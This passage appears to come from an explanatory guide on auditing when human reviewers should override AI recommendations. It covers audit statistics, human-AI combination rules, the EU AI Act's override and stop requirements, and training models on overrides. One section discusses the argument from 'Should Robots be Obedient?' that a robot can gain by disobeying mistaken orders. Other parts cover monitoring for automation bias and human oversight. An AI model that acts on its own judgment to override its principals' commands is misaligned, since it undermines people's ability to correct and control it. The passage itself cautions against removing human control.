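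Grouping the overrides by model confidence gives a less complete answer. The model's confidence was at least 95% in 150 of the 400 overrides, and 25 of these helped while 110 did harm. Of the other 250, 115 helped and 90 did harm, a net gain of 10 per 100 with a margin of error of 11. The insurer can conclude that its reviewers shouldn't override high-confidence recommendations so often, but it can't yet tell whether overriding the others helps.

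The audit should also break down the results by type of claim. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend examining override patterns by user group as well, which could show, for instance, that new staff override differently from experienced staff.

### How large a sample is enough?

For a random sample of *n* overrides in which a share *p* is helpful, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

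The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, at about 5 percentage points with 400 overrides and about 18 with 30. Because of the square root, a team needs four times as many cases to halve the margin.

The margin for the net result is wider because the helpful and harmful counts can both be off. For the insurer's 400 overrides, it is about 9 points, so the true net effect is probably a loss of 6 to 24 per 100. Because that range excludes zero, the insurer can be fairly confident that the overrides do harm overall. The insurer can also trust the breakdown by reason, where each margin is 13 to 15 points and the results are at least 30 points from zero.

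The estimate of 360 missed overrides is rougher. The margin of error on 4% of 600 claims is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true number could be from about 220 to 500.

Scores for individual reviewers are much less certain because the 400 overrides came from 12 people, or about 33 each. If 18 of a reviewer's 30 scored overrides were helpful, their observed rate would be 60%, compared with 35% for the team, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%.

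Chance distorts the results more when an auditor picks out the best score. If all 12 reviewers were equally good, with a true rate of 35% and 30 scored overrides each, the highest score would typically be about 49% and the lowest about 21%. An insurer that promoted the top scorer and retrained the bottom one would be acting on a difference due entirely to chance.

The remedy is to pull each score toward the group average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*:

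adjusted score = group average + *w* × (own score − group average)

*w* = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance due to chance)

With 30 overrides, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. If the 12 reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, the standard deviation due to real differences in skill is √(11.2² − 8.7²), or about 7 points. Then *w* is 49/(49 + 76), or about 0.39, and the reviewer's 60% becomes 35 + 0.39 × 25, or about 45%.

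The adjusted score is a better guess than the raw score at how the reviewer will do next time, because a very high score usually reflects both skill and luck, and only the skill will last. If the reviewer had scored 60% on 300 overrides, *w* would be about 0.87 and the adjusted score about 57%. The insurer should also compare reviewers with colleagues who handle similar claims, since some types of claim are harder than others.

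### When the reference answers are wrong

Adjudicators also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more as models improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by experts in each area. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's answer, bringing its final score to 49 of 50.

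Suppose a model is right on 98% of cases, the reference answers are right on 97%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, an auditor will mark the model wrong about 49 times, but in about 29 of those the model was right and the reference was wrong. If a reviewer overrode the model with the reference answer in those 29 cases, the audit would count every override as helpful, even though each one replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

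If the adjudicators' mistakes are independent of the reviewers', they pull the measured share of helpful overrides toward 50%. For example, if 30% of yes/no overrides are truly helpful and adjudicators are right 90% of the time, they will rate 34% as helpful (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If adjudicators and reviewers learned the same outdated rule about water damage, the adjudicators will approve every override that follows it.

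The insurer should therefore have some cases reviewed again, especially those where a highly confident model disagreed with the assessors. A new assessor should see the arguments for both answers and check the disputed point against the policy's text. The insurer should also recheck some cases where the model and the assessors agreed. If it rechecks only the disagreements, its corrections can only improve the model's score. This was a smaller problem for Chandra and colleagues, because a model is unlikely to arrive by chance at the same wrong number as an expert.

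Ambiguous questions cause similar trouble. After their final tests, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their problems had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they accepted the models' different choices. If an insurer's assessors keep disagreeing about the same clause, the clause may be badly written, and the insurer shouldn't count either answer as an error.

### When the override changes the outcome

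Teams that rely on observed outcomes face a different problem, because an override can prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose a model predicts a machine will need no maintenance, but an engineer overrides it and replaces a worn part. The machine then runs for a year without trouble. The records seem to show that the model was right and the engineer wasted money, although the machine might have broken down without the new part.

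If an engineer wrongly shuts down a good machine and the company scraps it, no later record will show that it would have kept working.

Unusually good outcomes after people override to take precautions are a warning sign. The company could look for evidence that the precaution didn't affect, such as by inspecting the part the engineer removed. Otherwise, it needs a randomized trial or adjudicators who judge the decision by what people knew at the time.

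### When reviewers change with experience

A short audit may describe how people treat a new model rather than how they will treat it a year later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They split the effect of assistance into two parts:

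overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The *immediate effect* is the change when a person first gets the model's help. The *habituation effect* is the further change from having used it before. If a model raises accuracy by six points for new users but only two for people who have used it for six months, the habituation effect is −4 points. The experienced users may have stopped checking the model's recommendations, or grown tired of its mistakes and started ignoring it. The number doesn't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people as well.

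They also define a *skilling effect*, which is how well people perform when they lose the model after using it for a while, compared with people who never had it. A negative result means the people who used the model have lost some of their own skill.

Randomizing case by case, as in the Dane County trial, can hide these changes. A reviewer who gets help on a random half of cases develops habits only about half as strong as those of a reviewer who always gets it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and full exposure makes reviewers agree with it 10 points more often, whether or not it is right. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial of this kind would understate the model's benefit by about four points. If reviewers instead tire of the model's errors and start ignoring it, the trial would overstate the benefit. Imai and colleagues looked for carryover between the Dane County judge's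 cases and found none, though their test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing decision-makers instead of cases. Some always get the model's help, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed many decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization: at least 175 when habits had a strong effect, and at least 833 when the effect of habits was half as strong.

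The insurer has only 12 reviewers, so it should settle for repeating its audit and comparing each period with the last. Early results may not last. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

### Testing whether the reasons are real

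The audit found that overrides labeled "unusual claim" were the worst, but reviewers may have chosen that label without thinking. Busy people often pick whatever is at the top of a menu. This may be happening if reviewers give a reason equally often for every type of claim, enter it within a second or two, or write comments that don't match it.

The insurer can test this by changing the order of the menu for a random half of claims. If "unusual claim" accounts for 30% of overrides when it comes first and 12% when it comes last, many reviewers are choosing it because of its position. Bad results for overrides with that label would then reflect hurried reviewing more than the difficulty of unusual claims. A short written reason takes longer to enter but is harder to fake, and assessors can check whether it fits the file.

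### What to watch between audits

Adjudication is slow, so organizations also need faster signals that something has changed. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested the feasibility of a service that tracks the quality of the images going into a radiology AI, the pattern of the AI's findings and how often radiologists agree with it. They present it as an early warning system. A fall in agreement can mean that the model has become worse, the patients have changed or the radiologists have become more suspicious, so it is a reason to adjudicate a new sample.

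A rise in agreement deserves the same attention. A low override rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking, although managers often treat it as a sign of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex. A steady decline in disagreement may be another warning sign. None of these is proof, because experienced reviewers also get faster and good models need fewer corrections.

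A more direct test is to plant some wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch, with a safeguard to stop the planted errors from taking effect. If the insurer plants 50 and the reviewers catch 20, their low override rate is not evidence that they review well.

Garcia-Agundez and colleagues presented work at a 2026 conference on whether clinicians' editing of AI-written medical notes changes over time. Yazdany cited it in describing IMPACC, a platform that monitors automation bias, loss of skill, and how much people use the AI. If clinicians edit less over the months, the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may have become less careful. A hospital would have to adjudicate a sample of notes to find out which.

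Organizations should set warning thresholds from their own baseline and revisit them as their mix of cases changes, as the Coalition for Health AI advises in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. For example, a 10% override rate might be normal for cases involving burst pipes but alarming for those involving stolen bicycles.

Regulation may make this kind of monitoring more common. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes doctors' overrides among the things to track under Article 72, which covers monitoring after a system goes on the market. But there is still little direct evidence about which monitoring methods work in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found that the strongest evidence came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted toward radiology. An organization in another field should therefore check its warning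 signs against adjudicated cases before relying on them.

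## Deciding who may override, and on which cases

The home insurer's audit found that overrides reduced the number of correct decisions by about 150 a quarter, although those based on a new fact fixed more errors than they caused. To decide what to change, the insurer can use the audit's figures to estimate how accurate its decisions would have been under other override rules.

| Rule | Accuracy |
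|---|---|
| Reviewers may override anything (the current rule) | 90.8% |
| Nobody may override | 92.3% |
| Reviewers may override only if the model's confidence is below 95% | 92.9% |
| Reviewers may override only because of a new fact | 93.5% |

These estimates assume that reviewers would keep making the permitted overrides as before. In practice people adapt to rules, and many of these policies fail for that reason. The difference between 92.3% and 92.9% is also small enough to be due to chance.

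### Restricting overrides

A company can reasonably leave overrides unrestricted where they clearly help, as they did for the spare-parts merchants whose changes raised profit by about 5%. Someone who knows something unusual can act on it at once, and the company spends nothing on enforcement. But overrides that raise profit now can lower it once the model improves, so the company should repeat its audit whenever it changes the model.

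Requiring a reason is a mild restriction that also produces useful data. It does little if the accepted reasons are too broad, as the Spanish banks found when loan officers kept citing future business. The insurer could ask reviewers to attach the document that contains the new fact, then check a sample of these documents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists written reasons and supervisor approval among measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. A reviewer who has to wait a day for a supervisor's approval may instead accept a recommendation they believe is wrong, and the log will record this as agreement.

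Blocking small adjustments suits forecasting, where small changes take up meeting time and rarely improve accuracy much. But if the minimum change is 5%, a planner who wanted to raise a forecast by 3% may raise it by 6% instead. A cluster of changes just above the minimum would suggest this is happening.

Overrides of a yes/no decision can't be limited to small adjustments, so the nearest equivalent is to block them when the model is very confident. At the insurer, this would have prevented about 275 harmful overrides a quarter, along with about 60 helpful ones. Those 60 corrected mistakes the model had made with very high confidence, so an automatic check based on confidence would have missed them too. The insurer would do better to send these overrides to a second reviewer than to block them.

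An organization can also limit overrides to people with a good record. Skill seems to last, at least among the bail judges, but it is hard to identify from a few cases. One of the insurer's reviewers made 30 overrides, of which 60% were rated helpful. The correction for luck lowers that to about 45%. About 15% of the insurer's overrides are neutral, so a reviewer does as much good as harm when 42.5% are helpful. This reviewer looked far better than their colleagues but can be expected to do only slightly more good than harm.

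People who lose the right to override also lose the chance to show that they have improved. While the insurer follows the model's recommendation, it could let them keep recording what they would have decided and have assessors score both answers. If following the model could seriously hurt a customer, a more senior reviewer should decide.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

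Under *learning to defer*, a system decides in advance whether the model or a person will handle each case. Nobody reviews the model's answer on the cases it keeps. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard rule:

send the case to the person if the person's chance of being right on it is at least as high as the model's

A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still be useful on the cases where the person is more accurate. Suppose a model reads 92% of X-rays correctly and a radiologist 85%, but on blurred images the model is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 80%. If one X-ray in ten is blurred, sending only those to the radiologist raises overall accuracy by one point, to 93%.

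To learn the rule, the system needs past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer. For each case, it can answer with a diagnosis or with "send to the person." Training makes it more likely to choose the second on cases like those the person got right.

Most such systems treat a person as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A system that uses only the radiologists' average would send them too few cases when they are fresh and too many when they are tired. Mou and colleagues therefore built a version that accounts for the time of day and how the person did on recent cases.

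They tested it on small pictures of subjects such as airplanes and frogs, using simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply after the 30th picture, the new version raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gains for the other two were about two points and one point. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but each person had given only 200 answers, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

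The method also worked on chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue there to make the methods easier to tell apart. A hospital should measure how much its own staff's accuracy changes before expecting a similar gain.

In the picture test, most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of good and bad periods. Withholding all information about the person's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. A hospital could perhaps get part of the benefit without new software by giving radiologists the hardest cases when they are usually at their best.

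A routing system can measure how well a person is doing only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor workers, and that people will oversee less of the model's work as it takes over more cases. If the model is confidently wrong, the rule will usually leave the case with the model, so no person will see the mistake.

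### Judging separately and combining the answers

An organization can also have a person and an AI judge every case independently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simple way to combine the two answers, which they call a *hybrid confirmation tree*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. For yes/no decisions, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI.

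Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If their errors are independent:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second and third cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly, where the AI was wrong and where the first person was wrong, respectively. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%. That is better than a person or the AI alone, and the second person is needed in 26% of cases.

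If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same people bring accuracy down to 95.7%. They can overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. Each person's odds of being right are 4 to 1, so their agreement is 16-to-1 evidence against the AI's answer. The vote therefore improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, this threshold is lower.

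Berger and colleagues tested the rule on more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets that other researchers had collected, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They used the answers people had given without AI help to calculate what the rule would have produced for every possible pair. In all ten datasets, the rule was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice. Where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap but did not close it.

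The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who received AI advice | Second person breaking a tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: share who sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: share who rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who already had their own answer rarely gave it up, whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, siding with it more often improved accuracy on average. But when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people who had received the AI's advice. An organization that uses people mainly to catch the AI's errors should therefore be wary of this rule.

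It also requires more work, because the second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving that role for the most skilled staff. The rule is a poor choice when people can barely do the task. In four of the datasets, the researchers also compared the rule with AI advice that came with an explanation. The rule did worse in three of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people alone identified only 51% of the time.

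A company can average forecasts instead of voting on them. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch proposed weighting the model's and the manager's forecasts equally. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 units, the manager forecasts 140 and the shop sells 115. The model is off by 15 and the manager by 25, but their average of 120 is off by 5. If the shop sells 90, both forecasts are too high, and the average is off by 30, which is worse than the model's 10 but better than the manager's 50.

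Over many forecasts, the result depends on how large the two sets of errors are and how closely they move together:

mean squared error of the average = (*m*² + *k*² + 2*rmk*) / 4

Here *m* and *k* are the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the model and the manager, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the model typically misses by 20 units and the manager by 30, and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two forecasts typically misses by 18, so the manager improves the forecast despite being much less accurate. If the correlation is 0.5, the average typically misses by about 22, and the company would do better to use the model alone.

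Managers should make their forecasts before seeing the model's, because seeing it first will probably make their errors more like the model's. Averaging the two forecasts can still help if they have already seen it. If a manager raises the model's forecast from 100 to 140, the average is 120, which halves the adjustment. This is useful for managers who tend to overshoot.

### Where people still correct models well

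Any policy an organization adopts should protect the overrides most likely to help. The clearest cases are when the person has a fact the model lacks, such as the plumber's report in the insurer's log. People can also help when the model has the right kind of data but the data are wrong.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the model wrong information, often a zero where a family did have a history. As a result, some scores were too low or too high, though most were right or nearly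 right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

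The staff could still listen to the call and look up the original records, which often contained the history the model had missed. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have always had the score, might not do as well.

Even the experienced staff investigated more than half of the calls wrongly marked as mandatory, though some of those calls may have warranted investigation for other reasons. They also corrected individual scores for more than a year, apparently without anyone finding the common cause. An organization that reads override reasons each week is more likely to notice when many of them mention the same missing record.

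Simple visual mistakes are another good target for human overrides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and similar questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text, so asking a model to think longer is a poor substitute for having a person check the image.

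A second AI model may not catch these mistakes either. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all got the same 61.8% of the counting questions wrong on each of three tries. That figure doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that the researchers added later.

Both tests make models look worse at vision than they would on ordinary images. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, built their test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also don't do better than models on every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models where things were in a scene after something had moved. On questions such as how many objects were near another one, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions, but people often gave the answer that had been right before the movement. An insurer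 might reasonably let reviewers correct a model's count of broken roof tiles, but it should test the reviewers before letting them correct the model's distance estimates.

### Should people keep the power to override a more accurate system?

Suppose an audit finds that overrides do harm on every type of case, and neither routing nor combining answers helps. If accuracy were all that mattered, the organization should stop people from overriding the system. Four main arguments support letting them keep the power to override.

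One reason to let people override a system is accountability. People harmed by a decision want someone to answer for it, and a person who couldn't have decided otherwise can hardly answer for it. But the person who makes the final decision is often the wrong one to blame. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, even though the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made mistakes, but the chief and the companies were responsible for the decision to use such a poor system. Accountability therefore requires someone with the authority to change or withdraw the system, whether or not front-line staff can change its answers.

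A second argument is that people disagree about goals. Even if a model predicts rearrest better than any judge, its accuracy doesn't determine how much freedom to give up for a small reduction in crime. This is a strong reason to keep discretion where the law requires judges to weigh such things. But judges may not weigh them well once they have seen a score. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. If people are really disagreeing about how cautious the system should be, the organization should settle that openly by changing the threshold.

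An audit can also miss rare failures. If 1,000 audited cases contain no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. For an insurer with 10,000 claims a quarter, that could mean about 30 disasters a quarter. Letting people override the model helps only if they notice these failures. The students in Zurich who saw only a summary of each case were no better at spotting the model's worst errors, while the child-welfare staff, who could check the original records, caught many of their model's worst errors.

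The fourth argument is safety. An audit describes how a system behaved in the past, but someone may later tamper with the system, or it may behave differently in a new situation. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, note that highly capable systems that ignore commands pose risks ranging from property damage to threats to humanity. It is reasonable to accept a small loss of accuracy for protection against harm on that scale, provided that the power to override offers such protection.

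Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that people must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful." Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. The policies may even make matters worse, because officials can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it.

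Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so. Green argues that a system that needs constant correction should be improved or no longer used.

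This is a convincing argument against relying on overrides to make a bad system safe. It is a weaker argument for taking away the power to override, and Green does not propose handing decisions over to algorithms. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable and that its form of human oversight works, and to get the public's approval, before using the algorithm.

As systems become more accurate, routine overrides are more likely to do harm, but the systems also have fewer flaws that a reviewer's presence could excuse. Some of the guidance Green examined suits accurate systems poorly, because it warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the law should treat its decisions as fully automated. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who disagrees with 5% of its yes/no recommendations to look independent will be wrong in at least four out of five of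 those cases.

### When obedience wins

Milli and colleagues turned part of this question into mathematics. In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot wants what the person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is, and the person sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve their own goals. The robot can obey, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate. They define:

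advantage of autonomy = average value of what the robot chooses − average value of following the order

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the two do equally well at every step only if the person always gives the best order. The ideal robot can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when what it has learned suggests that another action is better. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

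The proof assumes the robot's model covers the kinds of things the person might care about. Suppose someone always wants tea but presses the coffee button by mistake one morning in five. An obedient machine brings the right drink 80% of the time. A machine that learns from past orders will infer that the person prefers tea and eventually bring it every day.

Now suppose the person does want coffee one morning in five, whenever they have slept badly. If the machine has no information about their sleep, the orders look the same as before, so it will treat the coffee orders as mistakes and bring the wrong drink on those mornings. An obedient machine will always bring the right one.

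Milli and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. When the robot's model left out some of what the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant things, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving a robot a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

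They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If the orders often don't, the robot is probably missing something important and should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

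The guarantee also depends on the robot sharing the person's goals. A system with other goals may do harm by disobeying, however well it understands what the person wants, so the theorem does not justify removing human control from a system whose goals are in doubt.

An organization should investigate overrides that look like mistakes before dismissing them. If reviewers keep rejecting the same kind of recommendation, they may be repeating the same mistake, or the model may lack something that matters. The organization can tell which by checking a sample of those cases.

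### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require many organizations to preserve the power to override. Under the current wording, given in *Article 14* of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation," and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

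For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Under the amended Article 113, high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law, which include some medical devices and machinery, have until August 2, 2028.

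Article 14 does not seem to require that every employee be able to override. It refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned," so a bank could probably give that power to a few trained staff. Letting no one override a high-confidence credit decision would be harder to reconcile with the words "in any particular situation." Sending a loan officer's objection to a designated reviewer would be legally safer and would preserve some of the helpful overrides.

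The article requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good recommendations. Green would require evidence that people's changes improve decisions, but the article doesn't. A company could therefore satisfy the override requirement while its reviewers made a good system's decisions worse.

### Stopping a system and editing its answers

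Article 14 lists the power to override an output separately from the power to stop the system, and organizations should also assign them separately. Overriding well requires being right more often than the model on the cases where the two disagree, while stopping a system requires noticing signs that it has gone wrong, such as a sudden run of zeros in families' records. Someone who is worse than the model at ordinary cases may still be good at noticing such signs, and an audit of everyday overrides doesn't test that skill.

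A needless stop also does less harm than routine overrides. The insurer handles about 160 claims per working day. If its model is right 92.3% of the time and its reviewers, working alone, would be right 85% of the time, a needless one-day stop would cause about 12 extra errors. Routine overrides lose the insurer about 150 correct decisions a quarter, as many as a dozen or so needless stops would. It could therefore restrict editing severely, let any reviewer call a halt, and still make fewer errors overall.

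Some systems are dangerous to halt suddenly. A hospital that switches off its drug alerts may miss a lethal dose, so it needs a safe fallback, such as having a pharmacist check every order until the alerts are back on. Staff also need to know that they won't be punished for an honest false alarm.

A stop button is of little use if nobody can do the work without the system. The child-welfare staff could work without the score because they had done the job before it existed. The insurer's newer reviewers may never have decided a claim on their own, so the insurer should regularly give them some claims to decide without the model.

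## Deciding whether to train a model on its overrides

Overrides are appealing as training data because people who know the work have already corrected the model's answers. If an organization trained the model to give the corrected answers, each override would affect many later decisions instead of one, whether it was helpful or harmful.

The home insurer's model is right on 92.3% of claims, and its reviewers' final decisions are right on 90.8%. A model that learned to copy those decisions exactly would be 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the current one. Training on the overridden claims alone would be worse still, because the reviewers' answers were right on only 44% of them.

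### Could the model have known?

Before training on an override, the insurer should ask whether the override was right and whether someone with only the model's inputs could have worked out the right answer.

| | The model's inputs were enough | The model's inputs were not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Override was right | The file shows flood cover that the model overlooked. Train on the correction. | A plumber says by phone that the leak began before the policy lapsed. Keep the override, but add the plumber's report to the inputs before training on it. |
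| Override was wrong | The reviewer misread the date the policy ended. Train on the right answer instead of the override. | The reviewer refused a valid claim because the customer sounded evasive, and only a later repair report settled it. Leave the claim out. |

A correct override can still teach the model something false. Suppose the model refuses 100 claims in which the policy had lapsed before the customer reported a leak. In five of them, a plumber tells the reviewer that the leak began before the lapse, so the reviewer rightly pays. If the insurer trains the model on those five overrides alone, every lapsed policy in the training data is followed by payment, and the model may learn to pay all 100 claims, 95 of them wrongly. If the insurer trains it on all 100, the model will probably keep refusing them. It can pick out the five only if the insurer adds plumbers' reports to its inputs.

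The best overrides to allow are therefore not always the best ones to train on. In the insurer's audit, overrides based on a new fact did the most good, but the model had no access to those facts. Overrides made on the grounds that the model had misread the file did more harm than good overall, but the model could learn directly from the ones that helped.

Forecasts need a looser test. Nobody can tell from an application whether a particular borrower will repay, but a model trained on many similar loans can learn how often such borrowers do. The lender needs results from ordinary loans as well as overridden ones, since officers may have overridden the model because a borrower was unusual.

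### Random errors and shared errors

Training data can contain some wrong answers without doing harm. Suppose a model recommends asking the customer for more evidence on each of 100 claims that look alike to it, when the right answer is to pay them all. Reviewers override all 100, paying 60 and refusing 40. If the model learns the most common answer from these overrides, it will pay all 100, even though 40 of the overrides were wrong. But if the reviewers pay 40 and refuse 60, it will wrongly refuse all 100.

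Whether the errors cancel out depends on whether most people get that kind of case right. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show this with a vote among three people who are each right with probability *p* and make independent errors:

chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When three people label an item independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Adding more people moves both figures further from 50%, so collecting more labels makes the majority less accurate when each person is usually wrong.

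This can happen when people look for something rare. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or noncancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. People who seldom see a positive case become more inclined to say no, and because they share this bias, their errors don't cancel out.

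In a field experiment, the same researchers tested whether a model would learn this bias. They recruited 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes. Of the images without known answers, 20% showed cancerous cells. Labels that combined nine people's yes/no answers missed 28% of these cells. A model trained on the labels missed 24%, so it learned most of the bias.

Asking people for probabilities and then correcting them worked much better. The researchers used images with known answers to measure how far the estimates were off, then adjusted the rest:

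log-odds of corrected estimate = *α* × log-odds of original estimate + *β*

If *α* is 1 and *β* is 1.1, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes 56%, which changes the label from "probably noncancerous" to "probably cancerous." After the researchers corrected both the individual and combined estimates, the labels were wrong for about 9% of cancerous cells and about 3% of the others. When they corrected only the individual estimates, the labels were wrong for more than half of the cancerous cells, so it is important to check the final labels too.

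These participants labeled images from scratch and had no model to override. But an organization with enough adjudicated cases could use much the same method to measure and correct a bias its reviewers share.

### When doctors' edits become training data

Unsupported additions are common when clinicians edit AI-written notes. *Actionable Feedback* drew on 30,000 patient visits in which an AI system drafted part of the note and a clinician edited it. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that the drafting system's inputs didn't support. One of the researchers checked 20 notes and found that 80% of the flags were right, which suggests that about 45.6% of the notes contained such an edit (0.57 × 0.80).

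With only 20 notes checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 52%, and higher if the language model missed some unsupported edits. Many of these edits are probably true, since a doctor may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. But a model that learns to add test results that aren't in its input will make them up.

To test this, the researchers needed edited notes that they could share, so they built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small language models each drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of what each patient's doctor had written. The researchers then *fine-tuned* the three models (trained them further) on the edited versions of their own drafts.

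The table shows the results. The match score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a summary's medical terms overlap with those in the doctor's summary. The accuracy score runs from 1 to 5 and measures how well the earlier notes support the summary.

| Model | Match before | Match after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
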